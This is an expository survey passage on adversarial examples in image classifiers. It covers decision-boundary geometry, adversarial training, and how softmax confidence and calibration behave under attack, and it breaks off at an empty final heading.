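Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, showed that some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so a classifier can be fooled even by realistic inputs. They made images of letters by moving, rotating and stretching characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew the manifold exactly. For ordinary adversarial examples, however, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, which means that the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

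Stutz and colleagues then attacked the same kind of network by changing only the settings that produced each letter, such as its rotation, so every altered image was one that the data could have contained. These attacks also worked, though successful examples were much harder to find. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they used generative networks to approximate the manifold and again found on-manifold adversarial examples. The approximation was poor for faces, and most of the resulting images did not look realistic. In the experiment with concentric spheres, every misclassified point that the attack found was also a possible data point.

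Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. With more training images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors that an attacker has searched for. More data of the usual kind reduces these errors but does little to correct the boundary away from the manifold.

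### Directions that carry a signal

The accounts so far treat sensitivity to off-manifold directions as a defect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks use these small patterns because they help classify real images correctly. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker perturbs each image to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust.

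To find out whether such features exist, they perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it as that class. A picture of a dog, for example, still looked like a dog but had the label "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels:

| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
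|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong class determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because its images' visible content is misleading. If every dog in the training set has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call dogs cats in the test. To do better than chance, a network has to learn something from the perturbations that also applies to unaltered images.

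In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh showed that the perturbations also slightly strengthen robust features of the new class, and that a network can get a little accuracy from this leakage when the wrong class is chosen at random. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong answer. Goh also noted that the definition includes contrived features, such as a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues agree, but answer that networks trained on perturbations of such features would not have been accurate on unaltered images.

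Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples such that a new network trained on them does not learn to classify unaltered images. These examples also do not transfer, meaning they do not fool other networks. Ilyas and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can arise without non-robust features.

### How far the accounts conflict

Unlike a direction in which images never vary, one in which they vary slightly can carry a lot of information about their class. We can see this by changing the two-dimensional example so that the data lie near the axis instead of exactly on it. Let x average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Let y average 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If x and y follow independent bell curves within each class, a classifier that uses only x is right 84% of the time, and the average point of each class is 1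 from the boundary. The best classifier gives y 400 times as much weight as x. It is right 98.7% of the time, but the average point of each class is only 0.0125 from the boundary.

This boundary is also tilted so that it is almost parallel to the main direction of the data, but it tilts because y is informative, not because of overfitting. Tanay and Griffin's taxonomy allows for tilts that improve accuracy, but they guessed that the tilts in deep networks do not. Ilyas and colleagues' networks were accurate on unaltered images, which is evidence against that guess, at least as a complete explanation.

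Shamir and colleagues consider their account complementary to that of Ilyas and colleagues, and associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions. But they explain the "wrong"-label experiment without relying on signal in the original images. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance e below the cat images and e above images of the other class. Its adversarial examples move the cats down by 2e and the other images up by 2e. A second network has to separate these displaced images using the new labels. If its boundary also passes e from its training images, it lies where the first network's boundary was, so unaltered cats are on the cat side again. This requires the second boundary to pass less than 2e above the displaced cats. Shamir and colleagues support the argument with a diagram but don't measure that distance.

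Transfer between networks is harder to explain without a shared signal, and Shamir and colleagues call it their main open problem. Untrained weights can't explain transfer, because they are random and differ between networks. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to networks learning the same non-robust features. They trained five network designs on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training.

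The accounts also disagree about adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues argue that it deepens the dimples in a boundary that otherwise changes little. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it makes the network rely on different features. They proved that, in a model with two Gaussian classes, training against small L2 attacks leaves the estimated class averages unchanged but in effect adds variance in every direction. In the example above, a little extra variance barely affects x but can swamp y, so the classifier has to rely more on x and its accuracy falls from 98.7% towards 84%.

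### Separating the data from the attacker's paths

These accounts combine assumptions about where the data lie with assumptions about how an attacker may move. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, specifies the two separately. The data lie on a surface M, and a probability measure μ gives the share of the data in each part of it. For each point x on M, a set of admissible paths describes how an attacker may move, and a gauge measures the change from x to the point where a path reaches the decision boundary. The escape energy φ(x) is the smallest such change over all admissible paths. (Strictly, it is the infimum, since there may be no smallest one.) The escape set for a budget δ is

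X_δ = {x in M : φ(x) ≤ δ}

and μ(X_δ) is the share of the data from which an attacker with that budget can reach the boundary.

In the original two-dimensional example, with the boundary tilted to within 1 degree of the data, the point (1, 0) has an escape energy of 0.017 if paths may leave the axis and 1 if they must stay on it. Only the allowed paths differ between the two cases, since the data, the boundary and the gauge are the same. On-manifold and ordinary attacks differ in the same way, whereas Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's tradeoff between norms comes from changing the gauge.

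Huang also distinguishes between whether a short escape exists and whether a particular attack can find it using the information available along its path, such as gradients. A network can have a large escape set that one attack rarely reaches and another reaches easily. The theory defines these quantities and gives general laws for them, but it does not predict which directions training will leave exposed in a particular network.

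## The measured shape of decision regions

To choose between these accounts, it helps to know how close a trained network's boundary comes to real images, in how many directions, and whether it is flat there. We can find where the boundary crosses any straight line through the 3,072-dimensional input space by running the network at points along the line and noting where its answer changes.

### How to find a boundary

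Suppose a network labels one point "cat" and another "dog". To find where the label changes on the line between them, we test the midpoint, keep a half whose ends have different labels, and repeat. After ten tests, the remaining segment is about a thousandth of the original length.

Choosing the lines is the harder problem. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, started from an image and searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer while keeping every pixel value in range. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. To see whether the boundary is also close between these directions, they combined the directions at random and found where each combination crosses the boundary.

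They did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all classified correctly without perturbation. They used two network designs, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training at a perturbation size of 0.5.

### Distances in perpendicular directions

The table shows how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given L2 distance, for the 1st, 2nd, 5th and 10th directions that the search found. (Paiton and colleagues report these results as accuracies, which convert to whole numbers of images.)

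| Training | L2 distance | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 17 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 94 | 85 | 81 |

With ordinary training, a step of 0.25 was enough to change the answer for 89 images even in the tenth direction. The distance needed to change the answer grew mostly over the first few directions, and it kept growing slowly after the tenth. Even the 50th perturbation was hard to see.

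The boundary was usually close between the directions too, but for a few images it was much farther away there. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous areas. This contradicts both the guess by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets and a later proposal that sharp spikes in the boundary cause them.

Paiton and colleagues found 50 mutually perpendicular directions that cross the decision boundary for every image, which suggests that the boundary bends. If the boundary near an image were a single flat surface, the shortest perturbation would point straight at it, and every direction at right angles to that perturbation would run parallel to the surface and never reach it. With nine flat surfaces, one for each wrong class, an exact search would find at most nine mutually perpendicular directions that cross the boundary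 (ignoring the pixel limits).

But their search is greedy and inexact. At each step it takes the shortest perturbation it can find, and it never revisits the choice. If it misses the direction that points straight at a flat wall, it can cross the same wall many times. Ten mutually perpendicular directions that are all equally tilted towards a wall will each reach it at √10, or about 3.2, times its true distance. A single flat wall 0.08 away could therefore account for ten crossings at 0.25. The first distances do match those from earlier attacks, so a large miss is unlikely for most images.

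Another limitation is that the averages for random mixtures include only crossings inside the pixel cube. They leave out mixtures that reach the edge of the cube before the boundary, so they make the boundary look closer than it is in a typical mixture. For some numbers of directions, only about 40% of the mixtures remained with ordinary training and 60% with adversarial training. The problem is worse for MNIST, where most pixels are already at one end of their range. In six dimensions, about 90% of the MNIST mixtures left the cube before crossing.

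Before adversarial training, the ResNet's and WideResNet's decision boundaries were nearly the same distance from the inputs. Afterward, the WideResNet's boundary was farther away than the ResNet's, but this gap was much smaller than the difference adversarial training made.

### Which way the boundary bends

Curvature measures how sharply a surface bends in a given direction. It equals 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the bend. A circle of radius 2 has a curvature of 0.5, and a flat surface has a curvature of 0. At each point, a boundary in 3,072 dimensions has 3,071 mutually perpendicular directions along its surface, and it can bend by a different amount in each.

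Seen from the image, the curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the image, like a bowl around its contents, and negative where it bends away, like a ball seen from outside. The sign would flip if we looked from the other side. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as bowing inward, which could also mean a bulge. But they add that positive curvature is possible at the nearest point of the boundary only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. This restriction applies to a bowl, because the sides of a tighter bowl would be closer to the image than its bottom, but not to a bulge.

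The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in networks with smooth units, for 50 images in ten directions each. Every boundary point they examined was positively curved in some directions and negatively curved in others. With ordinary training, the average curvature was usually negative near the images. The boundary bent much more along adversarial directions than along random ones. It was also flatter between two test images than between an image and its adversarial example.

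Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found a similar pattern earlier, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), when they measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few, and many of the curved directions were the same for different images.

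They collected 200 of these shared directions and calculated what fraction of a perturbation's length lay within them. The fraction was 0.25 for random noise, as expected from √(200/3,072). It was 0.64 on one network and 0.60 on the other for adversarial perturbations, and only about 0.1 for the difference between two images. Noise within the shared directions also changed the networks' answers far more often than noise of the same length outside them.

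The shared directions could explain why a single perturbation can change a network's answer for many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) shows that such a perturbation exists if the boundary is positively curved in the same directions near most images. One can also exist if the boundary is flat but has a similar orientation near different images.

Paiton and colleagues criticise the earlier work's curvature formulas after testing them on spheres, where every curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had an average error of about 150 for a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. As printed, the formula removes the part of the calculation that lies along the gradient without first scaling the gradient to length 1. Fawzi and colleagues print the same expression but call it a projection. It is a projection only if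 the gradient is scaled first, so their calculations may have been correct.

Another formula, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues, had an average error of 0.1 on the same sphere. Adding one false zero to nine correct curvatures would produce exactly that error. In 3,072 dimensions, one extra zero would make almost no difference, so the criticism affects the precise curvature values more than the finding that boundaries are flat in most directions, which the newer measurements support.

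The sign of the curvature is less certain. Fawzi and colleagues write that the average curvature near ordinary images is negative, but they list it as positive for 97% and 94% of images in one table. Either way, the sign should flip when the image crosses the boundary, because a surface that curves toward one side curves away from the other. They used this flip to detect adversarial examples with more than 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet. However, the attack they tested wasn't designed to evade detection, and accuracy fell when the perturbations were larger.

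Even a slight bend in the boundary can greatly change the effect of random noise, because noise is much longer than an attack. For noise of length r, an average curvature of κ brings the boundary about κr²/2 closer than a flat one would be, or moves it farther away if κ is negative. With noise of length 5.5 and an average curvature of 0.01, the difference is 0.15, which is more than the distance to the boundary for many images. A boundary that is flat in most directions can therefore still give different results in a noise test than a completely flat one.

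### Corners or walls?

If the logits are linear functions of the input, the region where a class wins is an intersection of K − 1 half-spaces. The class's logit must be larger than each of the other K − 1 logits, and each comparison restricts the input to one half-space. The region has corners where the class's logit ties with several others at once. With ten classes, a region has at most nine walls, so even its sharpest corner narrows in at most nine perpendicular directions.

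The last layer of most networks works this way, but it takes the previous layer's outputs as input rather than pixels. Zou, Su and colleagues point out in *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* that every region in this hidden space is convex. If the space has more dimensions than there are classes, every region also extends to infinity. With 2,048 hidden units and 1,000 classes, the softmax output stays constant along at least 1,048 perpendicular directions. The earlier layers can bend and fold the boundaries, so a region in the input space need not be convex, and its boundary may have far more than K − 1 flat pieces.

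Noise affects a corner very differently from a single wall. Suppose an image lies three standard deviations of the noise from each of several perpendicular walls. (The standard deviation here is for one coordinate, not for the whole length of the noise.) The nearest error is equally far away however many walls there are, but the image must stay on the right side of every one. The chance of staying behind one wall is 0.99865. The noise moves the image towards each wall independently, so for N walls the chance is 0.99865^N:

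| Perpendicular walls | Chance of staying inside |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.987 |
| 100 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |

An attack would rate all four cases the same, but with 1,000 walls random noise changes the answer about three times in four.

In a linear classifier, the direction to each wall around a class depends on the difference between that class's weights and another's. All these differences share that class's weights, so the walls are not usually perpendicular. If the classes have random weight vectors of equal length, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, the directions to any two walls are about 60 degrees apart. Noise that moves the image towards one wall therefore tends to move it towards the others too, and the errors overlap. With 1,000 such walls, the chance of staying inside is about 0.83.

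The noise experiments by Ford and colleagues can help us look for corners in real networks. When noise causes errors 1% of the time, a single flat wall causing all of them would be 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away. If 1,000 perpendicular walls at equal distances caused them instead, each wall would account for only about one error in 100,000 noisy copies, so it would be 4.26 standard deviations away, 1.8 times as far.

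The measured distances mostly fit one wall, which is evidence against corners with hundreds of equally close, perpendicular walls. They don't rule out smaller corners, because nine such walls would increase the predicted distance by a factor of only 1.3. The greater distances for the adversarially trained network could come from a corner, from a boundary that curves around the image, or from an attack that failed to find the nearest error.

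Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of input space, each passing through an image, an error caused by noise and an error found by an attack. In the examples they discuss, the two errors lie in the same connected region, whose edge is nearly straight at the scale of the slice. Some other slices are more complicated. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that following the gradient in a straight line from an image often gives a good estimate of the distance to the boundary, which also suggests that the nearby boundary is not very jagged.

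These measurements are more consistent with a decision boundary that is nearly flat in most directions and curved in a small share of them than with one that has a sharp corner. The curved directions matter because adversarial perturbations lie mostly along them.

### Connected regions

Researchers have found no sign that decision regions are broken into many small pieces, even though regions with wrong classes lie so close to every image. Fawzi and colleagues tried to join pairs of images with the same ImageNet label by a path that stays within that class. When a straight line failed, they moved its midpoint back into the region and tried again with the two halves. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary images they tried. They also found paths when one of the images was random static or an image from another class, perturbed to get the same label.

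The regions are not convex, however. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* reports similar results for test images of ships. The straight line between two images stayed in the "ship" region for 89% of pairs, and a chain of such lines connected every pair.

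A connected region can still have holes. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes by joining four images of one class in a loop. They then tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the class, which would be impossible if the loop went around a hole. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops they tried on six ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, they succeeded for all 2,000 loops on trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 on networks with random weights. They had to adjust the random networks' logits so that more than one class appeared.

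The surfaces are made of small patches, and the method accepts the smallest ones after checking only their corners. These patches can be up to half a brightness step wide, averaged over all pixel values. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is an L2 distance of about 0.76, which is greater than the distance to many adversarial examples. The method could therefore miss a thin region of a wrong class that lies between the corners.

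Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate the area of a network's decision boundary from the share of random points that lie within a very small distance of it. This works because a thin layer's volume is roughly its area times its thickness. Among convolutional networks trained with different settings on three image collections, those with smaller boundaries were more accurate. The pattern was less consistent for networks not designed for images. The method uses the fast gradient sign attack to test whether a point is close to the boundary, which keeps the calculation fast but misses some close points because the attack fails on them.

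### Large changes to a few pixels

All the distances so far are L2 distances, which allow an attacker to change every pixel slightly. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) instead counts how many coordinates change and ignores the size of the changes.

Twenty flat boundaries can cut an input space into about a million cells, each defined by which side of each boundary it is on. A change moves an input from one cell to another if it pushes the input towards the required side of all 20 boundaries and is large enough. Changing any two coordinates can push the input towards 40 different combinations of sides. With 250 coordinates there are 31,125 pairs, which give about 1.2 million combinations. Many of these are duplicates, and in experiments they covered about 35% of the possible cells, but coverage rose quickly as the number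 of coordinates increased. With thousands of dimensions, changing two coordinates is therefore usually enough to reach any cell from any other.

For a ReLU network with m classes, Shamir and colleagues change only m chosen pixels. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's m outputs are linear functions of those pixels, so they can calculate how to adjust the pixels to move the outputs in any direction. They move the outputs step by step towards those of an image from another class, recalculating each time a unit switches. One extra pixel helps them get past places where a switching unit would otherwise stop them.

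They tested this on a small MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy. With ten classes, the argument calls for 11 pixels, and they chose the 11 that vary most among the training images. By changing only these, they made the outputs for a handwritten 7 match those for each of the other digits. Many attempts got stuck, so they restarted the search repeatedly. They never succeeded with ten pixels.

The method needs pixel values that can go as high or as low as necessary, which real images do not allow. It also measures distance by counting changed pixels, so a long detour that keeps changing the same 11 pixels counts as 11 changes, even though its L2 length may be enormous. Shamir and colleagues do not prove that the search always reaches its target. They show that the regions of all the classes come close to every image in number of changed pixels, but they don't explain why small changes to every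 pixel work so well.

### How adversarial training changes the shape

Adversarial training includes an attack in every training step. For each training image x with label y, the attack searches for the perturbation δ within the limit e that raises the loss most. The weights then change so as to lower the loss on the perturbed image, which keeps its original label. Training therefore tries to minimise the average over the training images of

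max loss(x + δ, y), over all δ of size at most e

If adversarial training succeeded completely, no boundary would come within e of any training image. In Paiton and colleagues' experiment, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 still had a boundary within 0.5, the limit used in its training, for 28 of the 100 test images. But only four images had a boundary that close in the tenth direction, so an attacker has fewer directions to choose from and also has to go farther.

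Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, especially near the images. The effect was smaller along random directions, where there was little curvature to remove. On the WideResNet, Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for only ten images, but the results were similar.

This doesn't tell us whether the flatter boundary makes the network more robust or is only a side effect. Training that penalises curvature directly gives better evidence. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 38.50%, compared with 0% for an ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks of the same design reach more than 50%, so reducing curvature appears to provide much but not all of the benefit of adversarial training.

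Adversarial training also changes which classes lie near an image. Paiton and colleagues counted the wrong classes found along the 50 directions and calculated their entropy, which is higher when more classes appear and when they appear equally often. Averaged over the ten image classes, entropy rose from 1.52 to 1.70 for the ResNet after this training, but only from 1.59 to 1.66 for the WideResNet, where it fell for four of the ten. Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even mix as a sign that the nearest wrong classes are less related to what the image resembles.

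However, the perturbations themselves seem to become more meaningful. Some ships altered to make the adversarially trained ResNet answer "car" gained parts that looked like wheels. One of these ships, changed by an L2 distance of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, but a horse changed by 1.2 was still clearly a horse.

### The best robust accuracy and its cost

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, achieved by a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel ranks a modified version of the network first, but uses the score that version had before a stronger attack lowered it. One of the first successful adversarially trained networks, published in 2018, has 44.04%.

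Bartoldson and colleagues' network classifies 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. How much accuracy it loses by being robust depends on which ordinary network we compare it with. RobustBench's own ordinary network gets 94.78%, only 1.1 points more, but it is much smaller and was trained without synthetic images. The best ordinary network in Bunzel's survey gets 99.50%, so the robust network makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

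Neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training, which would require an ordinary network with the same design and training images. Bunzel tried to approximate this by matching robust networks to ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10, the 96 matched robust networks at 8/255 were on average 7.6 points less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. On CIFAR-100, where the classes are harder to tell apart, the average gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 for the ten networks with an exact match.

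## How softmax turns a small crossing into high confidence

Decision boundaries determine which class a network predicts, but not how confident it is. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the boundaries in place but raises 60% confidence in one of two classes to 98%. To explain why networks are so confident about adversarial examples, we need to know how large the logit gaps are and how fast they change.

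### From logit gap to confidence

With two classes, the softmax formula simplifies to

p_1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

where g is the logit gap, z_1 − z_2. Nothing else about the input matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Each additional 2.3 multiplies the odds by ten.

With more classes, confidence depends on the gaps between the top class and all the others. For a given lead over the runner-up, confidence is lowest when all the other classes tie for second place:

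| Lead over the runner-up | Confidence, 2 classes | Lowest confidence, 10 classes | Lowest confidence, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 96% |

Softmax probabilities always sum to 100%, even if none of the classes fits the input. Logits of −90 and −100 give the same confidence as logits of 10 and 0, even though the first two are both very low.

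A large gap also doesn't mean the input is close to the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that if the input space is unbounded, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves farther from the data in almost any direction.

### At the boundary and just past it

The smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer leaves it at most 50% confident in the wrong one, because the perturbation ends at the decision boundary. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) examined such adversarial examples on adversarially trained networks. For at least 99% of these examples, the logit gap was well below the threshold that the paper's method uses to flag an input as easy to attack.

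High confidence requires a further step, but it can be a short one. Suppose a network with two classes has a logit gap of 10 on a clean image, and the boundary is 0.2 away in L2 distance. (This is realistic for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, since Paiton and colleagues found a boundary within 0.25 of 98 out of 100 images.) The gap falls from 10 to 0 over a distance of 0.2, so its average slope is 50 per unit of distance. For 99% confidence in the wrong class, the gap has to reach 4.6 in the other direction. If the slope stays the same, this takes another 4.6/50, or about 0.09:

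| Distance from the clean image | Logit gap | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | 7.6% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | 92.4% |
| 0.3 | −5 | 99.3% |

Halfway to the boundary, the network is still 99.3% confident in the right answer. Nearly all of the change in confidence happens within 0.1 of the boundary on either side. With a total perturbation of 0.5, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, the network would give the wrong class a probability of 99.99997%.

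A typical random step of length 0.3 changes the same image's gap by only about 0.3, so the confidence stays above 99.99%.

The assumption of a constant slope has some experimental support. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, choosing a target class for every image. The target's logit was mostly linear along the straight path from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The softmax output therefore follows an S-shaped curve like the one in the table. For one attack objective based on softmax outputs, the average gradient was about 2^-20 near the clean image and 2^-1 at the closest adversarial example, about 500,000 times larger. These measurements stop at the adversarial example, so they don't show whether the slope continues beyond it.

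### Why the slopes are steep

Networks usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives the correct class. With two classes and a gap of g in favour of the correct one, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)). It is 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero. Even after a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss by making all the gaps larger.

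Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how this happens for a linear classifier when a flat boundary can separate the training classes perfectly. After t steps of gradient descent, the weight vector is

w(t) = ŵ × log t + a remainder

The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class, and its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For almost all datasets, the remainder stays bounded, so the direction of the weights converges, but their length keeps growing, and so does the slope of the score.

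Let m be the distance from this boundary to the nearest training examples. If we ignore the remainder, the score at those examples is log t, which gives the correct class a probability of t/(t + 1). By symmetry, an attacker who pushes an input a distance m past the boundary gets the same probability for the wrong class. That probability is 99% after 100 steps and 99.99% after 10,000. The weights that make the network confident about its training examples also amplify the perturbation, so as training continues, the distance past the boundary needed for 99% confidence shrinks from about m after 100 steps to m/2 after 10,000 and m/4 after 100 million.

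Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for more than two classes, but for deep networks they covered only special cases, such as training a single layer. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for much longer than usual, without regularisation:

| Passes through the training data | Length of the last layer's weights | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
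| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

The network made fewer mistakes on the validation images, which it had not trained on, but its loss on them more than doubled because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes. If nearly all the final loss came from those mistakes, the average loss per mistake was about 13, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about two in a million.

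In a deep network, the effects of small weight increases multiply across layers. If a ReLU network has ten layers and no constant terms, making every weight 10% larger multiplies all the logit gaps by 1.1^10, or about 2.6, without moving any decision boundary.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily stop this growth. For a linear classifier with two classes, an attacker who can change each input feature by at most e can reduce the gap by up to e times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues show that adversarial training minimises the usual loss with this reduced gap. If the reduced gap is still positive for every training example, doubling all the weights doubles it and lowers the loss. They also point out that the penalty adversarial training effectively places on the weights can disappear once the classifier is confident enough.

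### Confidence in experiments

The fast gradient sign attack takes a step of fixed size regardless of how close the boundary is, so it often goes well past the boundary. This helps explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found their networks so confident in their mistakes. A maxout network on MNIST, for example, had an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes, which with two classes would correspond to a gap of only 3.7 between the logits. The attack fooled the one-layer classifier most often, but that classifier was the least confident in its mistakes.

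Adding random noise during training didn't reduce confidence in wrong answers. The two MNIST networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way averaged 97.3% and 97.8% confidence when they were wrong, compared with 81.4% for a network trained on adversarially perturbed digits.

A network can also be more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one. In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), a network classifies a photograph as a Samoyed with 40.1% confidence. After a perturbation of size 0.03, the network classifies the photograph as an Eskimo dog with 76% confidence.

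Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that lets the attacker choose how far past the boundary to go. For a target class t, it minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant times

max(largest other logit − z_t, −κ)

With κ = 0, this term stops falling as soon as the target ties for first place, so the attack gains nothing by going further. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that this setting generally produces examples close to the boundary, while high-confidence examples generally lie farther from it. With κ = 20, the term keeps falling until the target leads every other class by 20. If there are ten classes, that lead leaves the other nine with a combined probability of less than two in 100 million.

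Attackers benefit from a large lead because an example that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested whether examples made for one also fooled the other. The success rate rose steadily as κ, the required lead, increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

### Calibration and temperature

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, out of 100 predictions with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a network is from being calibrated. To compute it, researchers sort the network's predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

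In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that larger and more accurate networks had become overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but a 110-layer network's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. As in the long training run by Soudry and colleagues, the larger network's test error fell during one stage of training, from 29% to 27%, while its test loss rose. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration even beyond the strength that was best for accuracy.

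Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax. After training, they choose the T that gives the lowest loss on a separate set of images. For an overconfident network, T is greater than 1. The method is still commonly used, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls it the simplest and most effective way to calibrate a trained network.

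Dividing all the logits by the same number keeps them in the same order, so the boundaries don't move and every adversarial example still works. In the illustration above, a temperature of 2 halves the clean gap to 5 and the slope to 25. The boundary is still 0.2 away, but the attacker must now go 0.18 past it to reach 99% confidence in the wrong class, for a total distance of 0.38, which is still within the usual limit of 0.5.

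Rejecting inputs with low confidence doesn't change this conclusion. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence. A threshold set to reject the least confident 1% of clean images therefore rejects the same images, clean or attacked, at any temperature.

Calibration doesn't prevent overconfidence on adversarial examples, because it is measured as an average over ordinary data. A network can be perfectly calibrated on test photographs and still be 99% confident in its wrong answer to every adversarial example.

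Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, make the point about temperature with a formula. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the network, an upper limit on how fast its list of logits can change per unit of L2 distance. The difference between two logits can then change by at most √2 × L per unit, so no perturbation can change a correct answer if it is shorter than

logit gap / (√2 × L)

A temperature divides both the gap and L by T, so this guaranteed distance stays the same.

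Limiting L during training has a different effect because it changes the features and boundaries the network learns. Chiron and colleagues adjust the limit after each pass through the training data, dividing it by the temperature that would best calibrate the network at that point. This temperature is above 1 when the network is overconfident, which tightens the limit, and below 1 when it is underconfident, which loosens it. From four different starting values, the limit converged to about the same value, at which the network needed no temperature correction. Too tight a limit makes the network underconfident, because its logits change too slowly for it to be confident even where the classes are clearly distinct.

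### A defence that hid the gradient

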